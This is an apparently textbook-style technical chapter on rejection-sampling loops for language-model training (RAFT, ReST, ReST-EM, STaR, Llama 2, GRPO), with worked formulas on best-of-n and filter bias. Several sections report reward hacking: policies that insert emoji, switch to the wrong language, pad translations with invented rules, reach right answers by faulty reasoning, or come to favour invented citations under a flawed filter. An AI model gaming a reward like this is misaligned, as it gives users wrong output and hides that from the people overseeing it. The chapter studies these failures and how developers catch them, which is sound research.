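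RAFT was also tested with noisy rewards. In one version, a fifth of the prompts received a random reward shift that applied to all their responses, along with separate noise on each response. RAFT learned almost as well as it did without the noise. Noise sometimes causes RAFT to select the second-best response, but the selected response is usually still better than the policy's average. The result does not extend to a reward model that consistently prefers one kind of bad response.

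Ranking within a prompt has its own drawback, since it keeps the highest-scoring response even when every response is bad. If the four translations of the proverb had scored 0.41, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.10, RAFT would have trained on the one that scored 0.41, while ReST would have dropped all four.

Gulcehre and colleagues tried two compromises. One kept the translations above a given percentile for their own source sentence, and the gains became small beyond the 90th percentile. The other set a separate threshold for each sentence,

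τ(x) = γ · (highest score for x) + (1 − γ) · (average score for x),

and raised γ with each Improve step. With γ = 0.5, the thresholds in the invented batch are 0.97 for the greeting, 0.84 for the news sentence and 0.59 for the proverb. (The greeting's threshold is 0.966 before rounding, so its translation at 0.97 just passes.) Five translations survive, with at least one for each sentence.

Both compromises gave average rewards similar to those from a global threshold, so the bias towards easy sentences barely affected the average on this dataset. The average could still hide lower rewards on difficult sentences. A developer who uses a global threshold should therefore count how many prompts have at least one sample that passes it.

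### Does filtering resist reward hacking?

Gulcehre and colleagues claim that offline methods are less prone to reward hacking than online ones. A plausible reason is that the pool is fixed during an Improve step, so the policy can learn an exploit only if some of the sampled translations already contain it. An online method samples from the policy after every update, so rewards can strengthen a small tendency towards an exploit within a single run.

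Their main evidence is BLEU, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. The PPO policy's BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points on the validation set, while ReST's did not change. The drop suggests a problem with that PPO run, but it is weak evidence of a general difference between the methods. PPO had raised the average reward by only 0.7 points over supervised training. A policy that had found a good way to exploit the reward model should have gained much more, so the run may simply have gone badly. The human raters compared ReST only with supervised training, so their scores don't show whether PPO was worse.

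The human ratings also count against a broad version of the claim. The second Grow step raised the reward but did not improve on the first in human ratings, as would be expected from reward hacking. Each Grow step also makes ReST less of an offline method, because the new pool comes from a policy already trained on the reward model's mistakes. Gulcehre and colleagues warn that each Grow step increases the risk of overfitting to the reward model.

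Dong and colleagues tested RAFT for overoptimisation. They used their 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained two weaker ones as proxies, based on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). With either proxy, the gold reward rose and then fell under both RAFT and PPO, while the proxy reward kept rising or levelled off. With the GPT-2 proxy, RAFT reached a much higher peak in gold reward than PPO but then lost a large part of it. The fall was much smaller with the GPT-Neo proxy, which agreed more closely with the gold reward.

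The same problem appeared in translation, the task ReST was built for. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, ran RAFT with reward models that, like Metric X, score translations without a human reference. They kept the best of eight translations per sentence and ran 10 rounds with Llama 2 7B and 20 with NLLB, a smaller model built for translation. They judged quality mainly with BLEURT, a separate metric that correlates strongly with human judgements. With one of the reward models, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of four settings. BLEURT improved before declining in two of these and fell from the start in the worst.

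In one example from He and colleagues, the reward model gave 2.84 to a correct English translation of a Chinese phrase about the rules for drinking Red Label whisky. A translation into German instead of English scored 4.58. Another began correctly but went on to list five rules, such as never drinking alone, and scored 5.60. A single sample with either mistake can therefore outscore seven correct translations. They found that such errors could stay rare through the early and middle rounds and then increase sharply.

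The worst results came from NLLB on language pairs with little training data, such as Ukrainian and Czech. Average BLEURT on the test set fell from 59.4 to 41.4, largely because the policy wrote in the wrong language. In the same run, COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6. COMET compares translations with human references, but it belongs to the same family of metrics as the reward model. A developer using COMET as the only independent check would have seen steady progress.

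Rejecting any translation in the wrong language or of an implausible length raised the average BLEURT in this setting to 65.9. The rule works only for errors that a simple program can detect, and He and colleagues note that it misses many hallucinations (content with no basis in the source). Llama 2, which had no overoptimisation to correct, gained about 11 BLEURT points on the same language pairs with or without the rule. Overoptimisation thus varied greatly between models, even with the same reward model and selection method.

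An advantage of separating sampling from training is that developers can inspect the data before the policy learns from it. In an early run by Dong and colleagues, the reward model gave higher scores to responses containing emoji and the # symbol, and the policy soon began to insert them at random. The developers noticed the problem when the diversity of the selected responses dropped sharply, and they cleaned or deleted the affected samples. If they had not inspected the data, RAFT would have kept training the policy on those samples.

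The evidence supports a narrower claim than Gulcehre and colleagues make. Filtering a fixed pool of outputs once limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model, and in their study it produced translations that people preferred. Repeated passes with the same reward model remove much of that limit.

### Llama 2 and fresh reward models

Gulcehre and colleagues suggested retraining the reward model between Grow steps on human ratings of the latest policy's outputs, but left this for future work. Meta had already done something similar for its Llama 2 chat models. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used but least documented methods for training on preferences. *Llama 2* (2023) is useful partly because it reports a mistake.

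Meta trained five successive versions of its chat models, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from human preferences. The versions up to V4 used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. After that, Meta applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced. For each version, the latest model wrote K answers to each prompt, the best reward model then available scored them, and the top answer for each prompt went into the training set. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated these samples. Meta trained the smaller models on its answers, so they learned to imitate a stronger model.

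Annotators compared pairs of responses in weekly batches, eventually producing more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta used these to train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Before training each new version of the chat model, Meta collected preferences on the latest version's outputs. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on kinds of output it has not seen, and each version of the chat model produces new kinds.

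The comparisons also showed that these reward models were least reliable when two responses were close in quality. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model matched the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had marked one response as significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance, when they had found the difference negligible or were unsure. The top few of many answers are often close in quality, so a method that keeps only the best one may choose among them almost at random, even if the reward model is good at rejecting the worst answers.

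The mistake was that, through V3, Meta trained each version only on answers from the version immediately before it. The models improved overall, but some abilities got worse. The developers noticed from reading V3's outputs that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

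*Llama 2* describes the lost rhymes as forgetting but doesn't identify the cause. Selection may explain it. If the reward model scores rhymed and unrhymed poems alike, the top-scoring poems will include unrhymed ones, and V3 learns from those. The paper also says that each version starts again from the base model, as in STaR. In that case, an ability added by fine-tuning could reach the next version only through the selected answers, and it would fade if few of them showed it. Keeping older answers could preserve both such abilities and old exploits, so it would be sensible to rescore those answers with the newest reward model.

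Meta checked for reward hacking by also scoring the models with a second reward model, trained on a range of public preference datasets. The two reward models' scores had not diverged, and *Llama 2* suggests that repeatedly updating the reward model may have helped. This is a hypothesis, because Meta did not include models trained with a fixed reward model in the check.

Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2 more favourably against ChatGPT than other judges did. By their scores, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the advantage was smaller, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human evaluators of helpfulness preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons, preferred ChatGPT in 32.5% and called 31.5% a tie. These evaluations used different prompts and treated ties differently, so the figures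 don't measure the reward models' bias exactly. But a developer relying on the reward models alone would have expected a clear win, while the human evaluators found the two models nearly equal.

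## Choosing the settings of a round

Before running one of these loops, a developer must choose how many samples to draw, how random to make them, how many to keep, which model to fine-tune and how many rounds to run. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues varied several of these settings in *Beyond Human Data*, so their method, ReST-EM, is the main example here. The developer must also decide whether to use such a loop at all, because online reinforcement learning can learn from the same filter.

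### How ReST-EM works

ReST-EM adapts ReST to tasks where a solution is simply right or wrong. (The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two steps in a similar way.) Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on two datasets. MATH has 7,500 training problems in competition mathematics, and the filter compares each final answer with an answer key. The introductory part of APPS has 2,342 programming problems, and the filter runs each program on test cases. A round has three steps:

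1. *Generate.* The current policy reads a few worked examples and writes 32 solutions to each MATH problem, or 64 to each APPS problem, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. *Filter.* The developer keeps the solutions that pass, up to a maximum of 10 per problem.
3. *Improve.* The developer fine-tunes the original base model on the kept solutions until its performance on validation problems stops improving. The result generates the solutions for the next round.

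A round of ReST-EM on MATH generates 240,000 solutions and keeps at most 75,000. ReST's rising thresholds would have no effect here because the reward is either 0 or 1, so the same solutions pass every threshold between them. ReST-EM also excludes human-written solutions from the training set.

A small PaLM 2 model gained 5.9 points of accuracy on the MATH test set from training on its own solutions, and the largest one gained 6.3. Both gained less from human-written solutions, partly because the human data has only one solution per problem. But the model's own solutions still gave better results when Singh and colleagues used one solution of each kind for the same 5,000 or so questions. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

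The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, by contrast, gained nothing from its round on GSM8K. MATH is harder than GSM8K, so the largest PaLM 2 model probably had more left to learn.

### Samples and temperature

The temperature, T, controls how random the samples are. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the probability of choosing that token is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.7, these become about 81%, 14% and 5%. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

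STaR uses greedy decoding. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of using hints, but the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with greedy decoding and no hints. ReST-EM, however, works well at a temperature of 0.7.

Both groups wanted to avoid correct answers reached by incorrect reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that higher temperatures produced many more of these. On arithmetic, the model's scratchpads became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that hints also produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, so they left hints out and relied on sampling.

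The strength of the starting model may explain much of the difference. If a model solves a problem soundly with probability p and reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning with probability q, the faulty share of the kept solutions is

q / (p + q).

If 3% of a model's samples are sound solutions (p) and another 2% are faulty but pass the filter (q), 40% of the kept solutions are faulty. If p is 35% and q is still 2%, only about 5% are. GPT-J began with an accuracy of only 3.1% on GSM8K. On MATH, which is harder, the largest PaLM 2 model got 44% of problems right before any self-training, when the most common of 64 sampled answers was used. Raising the temperature tends to lower p for a weak model, because a long solution has many tokens at which the model can go wrong.

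Other differences may have helped ReST-EM. Its answers are harder to guess than the multiple-choice answers in CommonsenseQA, and it sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which rules out the least plausible ones. Neither study tested these explanations. Singh and colleagues report no runs at other temperatures, so 0.7 worked for them but isn't known to be the best temperature.

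As in RFT, drawing many samples yields passing solutions to problems that a single greedy attempt would miss, but it uses more compute, since ten samples take roughly ten times as long to generate as one. A developer can compare temperatures before training by drawing samples at two or three settings and reading some of the solutions that pass. Solutions to hard problems are the best ones to read, because p is small there and the faulty share is likely to be highest.

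### A cap on solutions per problem

Without a cap, easy problems dominate the training set. Take three problems with pass rates of 90%, 30% and 3%, and 32 samples of each:

| Problem | Expected number correct | Kept with a cap of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (90%) | 29 | 10 |
| Medium (30%) | 10 | 10 |
| Hard (3%) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

With no cap, a problem's weight in training is proportional to its pass rate, so the easy problem supplies 29 of the 40 training examples and the hard problem only 1. The cap cuts the easy problem's share from about 73% to 48% and doubles the hard problem's share, though only to 5%.

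*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) used no cap and found a severe imbalance. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model wrote 192 solutions to each of 100 problems. In each problem, it had to filter and transform a range of integers in several steps, then report a count, sum or similar result. The 34 hard problems contributed only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions, or 7.5%. Fine-tuning on these solutions did not help with hard problems in the test set. The base model solved 29.0% of them, and the models trained by rejection sampling averaged between 23.3% and 29.7%, depending on the mix of training problems.

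Chaudhry suggests that a cap might have improved these results but did not test one. Singh and colleagues don't report a run without their cap, so these experiments don't show how much it helps. A very low cap discards the variety of solutions that helped LLaMA-7B on GSM8K. It makes sense to remove duplicates before applying the cap, because otherwise the ten kept solutions may all be the same. A cap can't help with a problem that has no correct samples.

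### Which model to fine-tune

ReST continues training the policy from the previous round, while STaR and ReST-EM restart from the base model each round. Singh and colleagues compared the two options on APPS, using a small PaLM 2 model specialised for code. Both gave similar accuracy on APPS, but restarting from the base model gave substantially better results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used in training.

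A likely explanation is that a restarted model has been fine-tuned only once from the base model, however many rounds went into producing its data. If training continues from the previous round's model instead, changes accumulate over the rounds, and some may damage abilities that the training problems don't use. The largest models trained with ReST-EM showed no major loss on any of the 23 varied tasks in the Big-Bench Hard benchmark.

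Koh and colleagues found that continuing from the last policy beat restarting on all six datasets, but they tested each model on the kind of problem it had trained on. Singh and colleagues also found no advantage in restarting on such problems, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. A developer who needs a model for one narrow task may do better to continue, while one who needs a general model has a reason to restart.

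Restarting has drawbacks too. Abilities can fade between rounds, which may be why Llama 2 got worse at rhyming. The model also has to relearn the basics of the task in every round, so each round needs more training. Whichever option they choose, developers need to test the model on related problems outside the training set to detect losses like the one on HumanEval, which did not show up in APPS scores.

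### How many rounds to run

Most of the gain usually comes early. On MATH, the largest PaLM 2 model improved for three rounds, but only slightly after the first. With training on APPS, the first round produced most of the gain, and the second made the model worse on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen no reason to stop.

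Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has less than a third as many training problems as MATH and each round draws new solutions to the same problems. Lambert also warns that reusing every prompt from the first stage of supervised fine-tuning, the simplest way to choose prompts for rejection sampling, can cause some overfitting.

Although later rounds add little, sampling over several rounds did better than drawing all the samples at once when Singh and colleagues compared the two on MATH. Drawing three times as many solutions from the base model and fine-tuning once gave 40.3% accuracy, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Three rounds draw the same total number of samples as the single large round, so the 1.6-point difference is a fair estimate of how much sampling from an improved policy helps.

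The difference is also small and comes from a single set of runs. In another of their experiments, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 2,000, which they attributed to random variation between fine-tuning runs. However, several small rounds also beat one large round in the V-STaR experiments.

Later results on code also show quick saturation. *ReST-RL* reports two rounds of a baseline similar to ReST-EM, except that the baseline used DPO and so also learned from failed programs. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on six coding benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.3% in the first round and to 52.6% in the second. For three other models, the second round changed the average by 0.3 points or less.

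The right number of rounds depends on how many samples each round draws. STaR needed 36 rounds on GSM8K even without hints, but it made only one attempt per problem in each round. For a loop that draws dozens of samples per problem, two or three rounds is a reasonable plan, with a held-out test after each.

### Comparison with online reinforcement learning

An online method draws new samples every few updates and also learns from the failures. The most common one for reasoning tasks is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward r_i with the others:

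A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive A_i and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. In the pencil problem, the three solutions with the right answer each get A_i = +1.29, and the five with a wrong answer each get −0.77. If all eight had been right or all wrong, every A_i would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. PPO, an older method, estimates the expected reward with a second neural network instead of a group average.

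The answer key is the same in both cases, so the comparison comes down to how much the failures and the fresher samples are worth. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared several methods on about 860,000 maths problems with known answers. Their version of RAFT drew four solutions to each of 1,024 problems per round and kept all the correct ones. They tuned each method separately and averaged accuracy over three maths benchmarks:

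| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ is RAFT with a correction borrowed from PPO. The policy takes more than one training step on each batch, so it moves away from the policy that generated the samples. RAFT++ weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio so that a single batch can't raise a token's probability too far. Without clipping, the weights gave worse results than plain RAFT. With both weighting and clipping, training only on correct solutions came within a point of GRPO.

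Chaudhry found a much larger gap on the counting problems. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher than rejection sampling fine-tuning, depending on the mix of training problems, even though Chaudhry tuned only rejection sampling. With a mix of easy, medium and hard problems, the base model scored 67.3%, rejection sampling 69.6% and GRPO 78.8%. Most of GRPO's gain with this mix came from hard problems.

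The two results are compatible because they come from very different methods, both called rejection sampling. Xiong and colleagues resampled continually and had a huge supply of problems. Chaudhry sampled once from the base model and then trained for several epochs on solutions to at most 100 problems. When Chaudhry ran three rounds instead of one, on 73 problems that the base model solved some of the time, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, closing about 30% of the 10.9-point gap. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times in the same comparison. The 30% is a rough figure because the 3.2-point gain barely exceeds the 2.3 points by which a score could change when Chaudhry re-evaluated the same model on another machine. All of these results come from one synthetic task and one small model.

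On code, the gap between GRPO and the DPO-based loop depended heavily on the model. In *ReST-RL*, GRPO scored 6.4 points higher after two rounds for Qwen3-8B but only 0.5 points higher for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. The comparison is slightly biased towards GRPO because its reward included two extra terms. The paper's own hybrid of filtering and GRPO did better than either, scoring 65.5% on Qwen3-8B compared with 59.0% for GRPO alone.

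### What the failed samples contribute

Training on failed samples can hurt as well as help. Xiong and colleagues tested a basic version of REINFORCE that gives correct solutions a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. Its performance improved markedly when they dropped the problems on which every solution was wrong. On such a problem, the update makes everything the model wrote less likely but has no correct solution to reinforce. GRPO ignores these problems automatically, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that this accounts for most of its advantage over REINFORCE. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO also does, made little difference.

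Rejection sampling also ignores these problems, since they yield no correct solutions to keep. But it lacks the contrast between right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, this seemed to matter mainly late in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++ lost entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its choices, much faster than GRPO. A policy that keeps writing the same few solutions has little chance of finding a new one. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, entropy and later gains both held up better.

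Chaudhry tested whether GRPO's advantage comes simply from ignoring uninformative problems. If it did, removing those problems in advance should let rejection sampling catch up. Using only problems that the base model solved in one to seven of eight attempts did not help. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the full mix, a difference small enough to be noise. The remaining possible causes are the failed samples, the frequent resampling and GRPO's higher learning rate, which the experiment can't separate.

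In these comparisons, GRPO is usually at least as accurate as a rejection-sampling loop for developers who have a reliable answer key and can run online training. A loop is simpler to run and lets developers inspect the data before training. For developers who want to keep these advantages and narrow the accuracy gap, the obvious first step is to sample more often.

### Accuracy and diversity

A model can become more accurate on a single attempt while solving fewer problems over many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. For a problem with pass rate p, it is

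pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 5%. Its average pass@1 is 27.5%, and its average pass@64 is about 98%. If training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.5%, pass@1 rises to about 45% while pass@64 falls to about 64%. The drop in pass@64 matters to anyone who plans to sample many answers and pick the best. It also matters for the next round of training, which can only learn from problems that the policy sometimes solves.

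After ReST-EM training, the largest PaLM 2 model had a higher pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tried, though the gain was usually largest at k = 1. Its accuracy by majority vote over 64 samples rose from 44.0% to 48.8%.

Results for online methods are less favourable. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems within 64 attempts (pass@64), and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. The difference is within the margin of error, but GRPO clearly made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. Single-round rejection sampling did not raise pass@64 either. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports a similar pattern on competitive programming, where GRPO with a graded reward improved pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@128.

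The loss of variety can spread to problems that the model has never solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with repeated sampling from the base model on the same training questions. The trained policy eventually solved fewer questions than the base model, and its answers became less varied even on the unsolved ones. Learning to answer some questions confidently apparently made the policy more repetitive on the rest, where varied attempts would help most.

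Chance alone can start this process. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a toy experiment with three equally correct answers. GRPO gives every correct sample in a group the same credit, so whichever answer happens to appear most often is reinforced most and appears more often next time. Even when all three answers started equally likely, the policy ended up giving only one of them. Its accuracy remained high throughout, so monitoring the reward would not have revealed the loss of the other two answers.

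It isn't settled whether training only on successes makes this worse. The entropy curves of Xiong and colleagues suggest that it does, and Chaudhry cites 2025 work by Zhu and colleagues in which reinforcing only correct samples raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger k. But in *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains models to shorten formal mathematical proofs, Expert Iteration gave better results than reinforcement learning when the model had 32 attempts and worse results when it had one. The amount of training may matter more than the type. RAFT++ made many small updates, each on samples from a slightly narrower policy, while Expert Iteration usually runs for a few large rounds. Developers can check for the problem by tracking pass@k at a large k alongside pass@1, using the same sampling temperature each time.

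### Rejection sampling in larger training pipelines

Developers often combine the two approaches. The textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* notes that the technique can follow instruction fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or reinforcement learning with a verifier. Llama 2 used it before reinforcement learning, to prepare a policy for PPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential Chinese reasoning model, places it between two stages of reinforcement learning:

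1. The developers fine-tuned a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on thousands of long worked solutions.
2. They trained it with GRPO on reasoning tasks, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. They sampled solutions from the resulting policy, kept the correct ones, and used them for supervised fine-tuning together with data on writing and other tasks.
4. They ran a final stage of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and less harmful as well as better at reasoning.

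According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the third stage used about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and 200,000 other examples from DeepSeek-V3 or its training data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that the developers trained for two epochs and started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base instead of continuing from the reinforcement-learning policy.

This is the same choice of checkpoint as in ReST-EM, but here the purpose is to transfer an ability from one model to another. An earlier model learns to solve the problems through reinforcement learning. Developers then use rejection sampling to turn its outputs into a dataset, which they can clean, mix with other material and use to train a fresh model. One round is enough for this. The fresh model learns whatever the filter accepts, including any bad habits that the earlier model picked up from its reward.

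DeepSeek published this design in January 2025, so it doesn't show how every laboratory trains its models now. In October 2026, Chaudhry described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, most often through GRPO, as a standard way to improve reasoning. In such pipelines, rejection sampling serves more to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, or to transfer what the model has learned, than to replace reinforcement learning.

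## What repeated selection does under a correct and a flawed reward

Simple arithmetic explains much of what several rounds of selection do to a policy, including how a flawed filter can produce large gains in the first rounds and then undo them.

### One round as reweighting

Consider a single prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy writes output y, and let a(y) be the chance that the filter keeps y. An output enters the training set only if the policy writes it and the filter keeps it, so its share of the training set is proportional to p₀(y)·a(y). A policy that reproduces the training set exactly is therefore

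p₁(y) = p₀(y)·a(y) / A₀, where A₀ = Σ_y p₀(y)·a(y).

A₀ is the acceptance rate, the fraction of all samples that the filter keeps. The second round multiplies by a(y) again, so after k rounds

p_k(y) ∝ p₀(y)·a(y)^k.

If the filter keeps one output twice as often as another, the odds of the first over the second double every round. Three rounds multiply the odds by 8, and ten rounds by about 1,000.

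The formula assumes that the developer draws unlimited samples, that the new policy fits the kept samples perfectly, that the filter stays the same, and that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. No real loop meets these conditions. Fine-tuning usually moves a policy only part of the way towards its training data, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its speed.

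A keep chance between 0 and 1 can arise in two ways. The filter may be partly random, as when a language-model judge scores the same text differently from one run to the next. Or y may stand for a type of output, such as summaries that open with a confident claim, and the filter keeps only a fraction of the outputs of that type. If fine-tuning teaches the policy the type more than the exact wording, the policy generates new outputs of that type in the next round, and the filter keeps about the same fraction of them.

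### What the loop maximises

*Beyond Human Data* derives ReST-EM from expectation-maximisation and arrives at the same update. Let O be a yes/no variable that equals 1 when an output is good enough, with p(O=1|y) = a(y). The aim is to maximise the chance that a sampled output is good enough:

log p(O=1) = log Σ_y p_θ(y)·a(y),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. This is the logarithm of the acceptance rate. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible text, so EM works with a lower bound. For any distribution q over outputs,

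log Σ_y p_θ(y)·a(y) ≥ E_q[log a(y)] − KL(q ‖ p_θ).

The E-step holds the policy fixed and chooses the q that maximizes the bound. This q is proportional to p_θ(y)·a(y), which is the distribution of the kept samples. The M-step holds q fixed and moves the policy as close to it as possible through supervised fine-tuning on those samples. After the E-step, the bound equals the log acceptance rate. If the fine-tuned policy fits the kept samples better than the old one did, the bound rises, and the acceptance rate must rise too.

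With a perfect fit, the size of the rise is

A₁ − A₀ = Var(a) / A₀,

where the variance is taken over the policy's own outputs. A round gains most when the filter treats those outputs very differently, and nothing when it treats them all alike.

Zelikman and colleagues relate STaR to policy-gradient reinforcement learning instead. They take the expected number of correct answers, J, as the objective. For one problem, its gradient is

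∇J = E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ],

where r̂ and ŷ are the sampled rationale and answer. The indicator 1(ŷ = y) is 0 for a wrong answer, so failed attempts contribute nothing, just as if a filter had removed them. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient on the kept samples points in the same direction as ∇J. The two methods differ after that, because a policy-gradient method draws new samples from the changed policy while the loop continues to train on the old ones. STaR is also only an approximation at the start, since it makes one greedy attempt per problem instead of sampling.

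Both derivations imply progress on the acceptance rate, and neither requires the filter to be correct. An exploit that the filter accepts counts towards that rate as much as a good answer does.

### An exact filter finishes in one round

A deterministic verifier that never errs keeps each output with probability 1 or 0. Raising 1 or 0 to the power k changes nothing, so p₁, p₂ and p₁₀ are all the same policy. On the pencil problem, every sample after the first round would pass.

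ReST-EM nevertheless improved for three rounds on MATH, and STaR for many more on its own tasks, so the later gains must come from something the assumptions exclude. One possibility is that training on solved problems makes the policy better at unsolved ones, which then supply new training examples. Finite sampling also matters, because a problem with a pass rate of 1% yields no correct solution in 32 samples about 72% of the time, and so may enter the training set only in a later round. A later round can also continue fine-tuning that an earlier round left incomplete.

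A yes/no filter with a fixed blind spot also does its direct harm in the first round. In the pencil example, the share of the solution with cancelling errors rises to one in three in that round and then stays there. The formula doesn't account for any further spread of faulty working in later rounds, which may come from generalisation, such as a habit of careless arithmetic that passes the filter on many problems.

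### Repeated best-of-n

In best-of-n selection, an output's chance of being kept depends on its competitors, so it isn't fixed. Suppose scores are continuous, so ties never happen. For an output y, let u be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than y. If y is drawn at random from the starting policy, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The best of n samples has a rank of at most u only if all n samples do, which has probability u^n. After perfect fine-tuning, the ranks of single samples from the new policy follow this distribution. The best of n samples from the new policy therefore has a rank of at most u with probability (u^n)^n, or u^(n²). After k rounds the probability is u^(n^k), the same as for best-of-n^k from the starting policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to imitate selection from very many samples by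 repeating a small selection many times.

The KL divergence follows from the same distribution. Write N for n^k. The density of u is N·u^(N−1), and the average of ln u under this density is −1/N, so the divergence from the starting policy is

ln N + (N − 1)·(−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives this result and the win rate, N/(N + 1), which is the chance that the selected output scores higher than a single sample from the starting policy.

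| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent to | KL from the starting policy | Win rate by the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | best-of-8 | 1.20 nats | 88.9% |
| 2 | best-of-64 | 3.17 nats | 98.5% |
| 3 | best-of-512 | 5.24 nats | 99.8% |

The third round adds only 1.3 points to the win rate but about 2 nats to the KL divergence from the original policy. A developer who compares each policy only with the previous one would miss this, because that divergence is 1.20 nats in every round. Developers should therefore also measure divergence from the original policy.

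As with a single round, these divergences are only upper limits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* describes a model with two equally likely outputs. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the model draws, but the formula gives 5.24 nats for N = 512. The paper shows that the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the largest probability of any single output. If δ is one in a billion, which it could easily be for a long answer, the error at N = 512 is below 0.001 nats. The formula may be badly wrong for one-word answers.

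Repeated best-of-N can spread an exploit quickly. If 1% of the starting policy's outputs are exploits that outscore everything else, best-of-N selects an exploit with probability 1 − 0.99^N. The exploit share would be 7.7% after one round of best-of-8, 47% after two and 99.4% after three.

Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, and they conjecture that this makes it more robust to reward hacking. The margin by which an exploit outscores other responses doesn't matter, but an exploit that reliably scores even slightly higher will still come to dominate the model's outputs over repeated rounds.

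Real loops move more slowly than this. Ten rounds of best-of-8 would in theory equal choosing the best of a billion samples, but fine-tuning cannot reproduce selection that extreme. Still, the translation errors that He and colleagues found followed the same general course, staying rare for many rounds and then increasing sharply.

### A worked example with a flawed filter

Suppose that a policy writes three types of output. At the start, 70% are ordinary, 29% are good and 1% are exploits, which might be answers that cite impressive but invented sources. The filter is a reward model with a threshold. It keeps 10% of ordinary outputs, 50% of good ones and 90% of exploits. These numbers are invented, and the formula gives the following shares:

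| After round | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Acceptance rate in that round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | |
| 1 | 31% | 65% | 4% | 22% |
| 2 | 8% | 83% | 9% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 82% | 16% | 51% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 73% | 27% | 56% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 61% | 39% | 60% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 46% | 54% | 66% |

The flawed filter works very well for the first two rounds, removing most of the ordinary outputs and nearly tripling the good share. The good share then falls, while the acceptance rate keeps rising, as EM guarantees. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think all six rounds had succeeded.

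Each round multiplies a type's share by its keep chance divided by the acceptance rate, which is the average keep chance. Good outputs have a 50% keep chance, so their share grows while the acceptance rate is below 50%. In round 3, the rate rises slightly above 50%, and their share starts to fall.

The ratio of exploits to good outputs starts at 1 to 29 and grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, every round, so exploits outnumber good outputs in round 6. Making exploits ten times as rare at the start would delay this by only about four rounds, because 1.8⁴ is more than 10.

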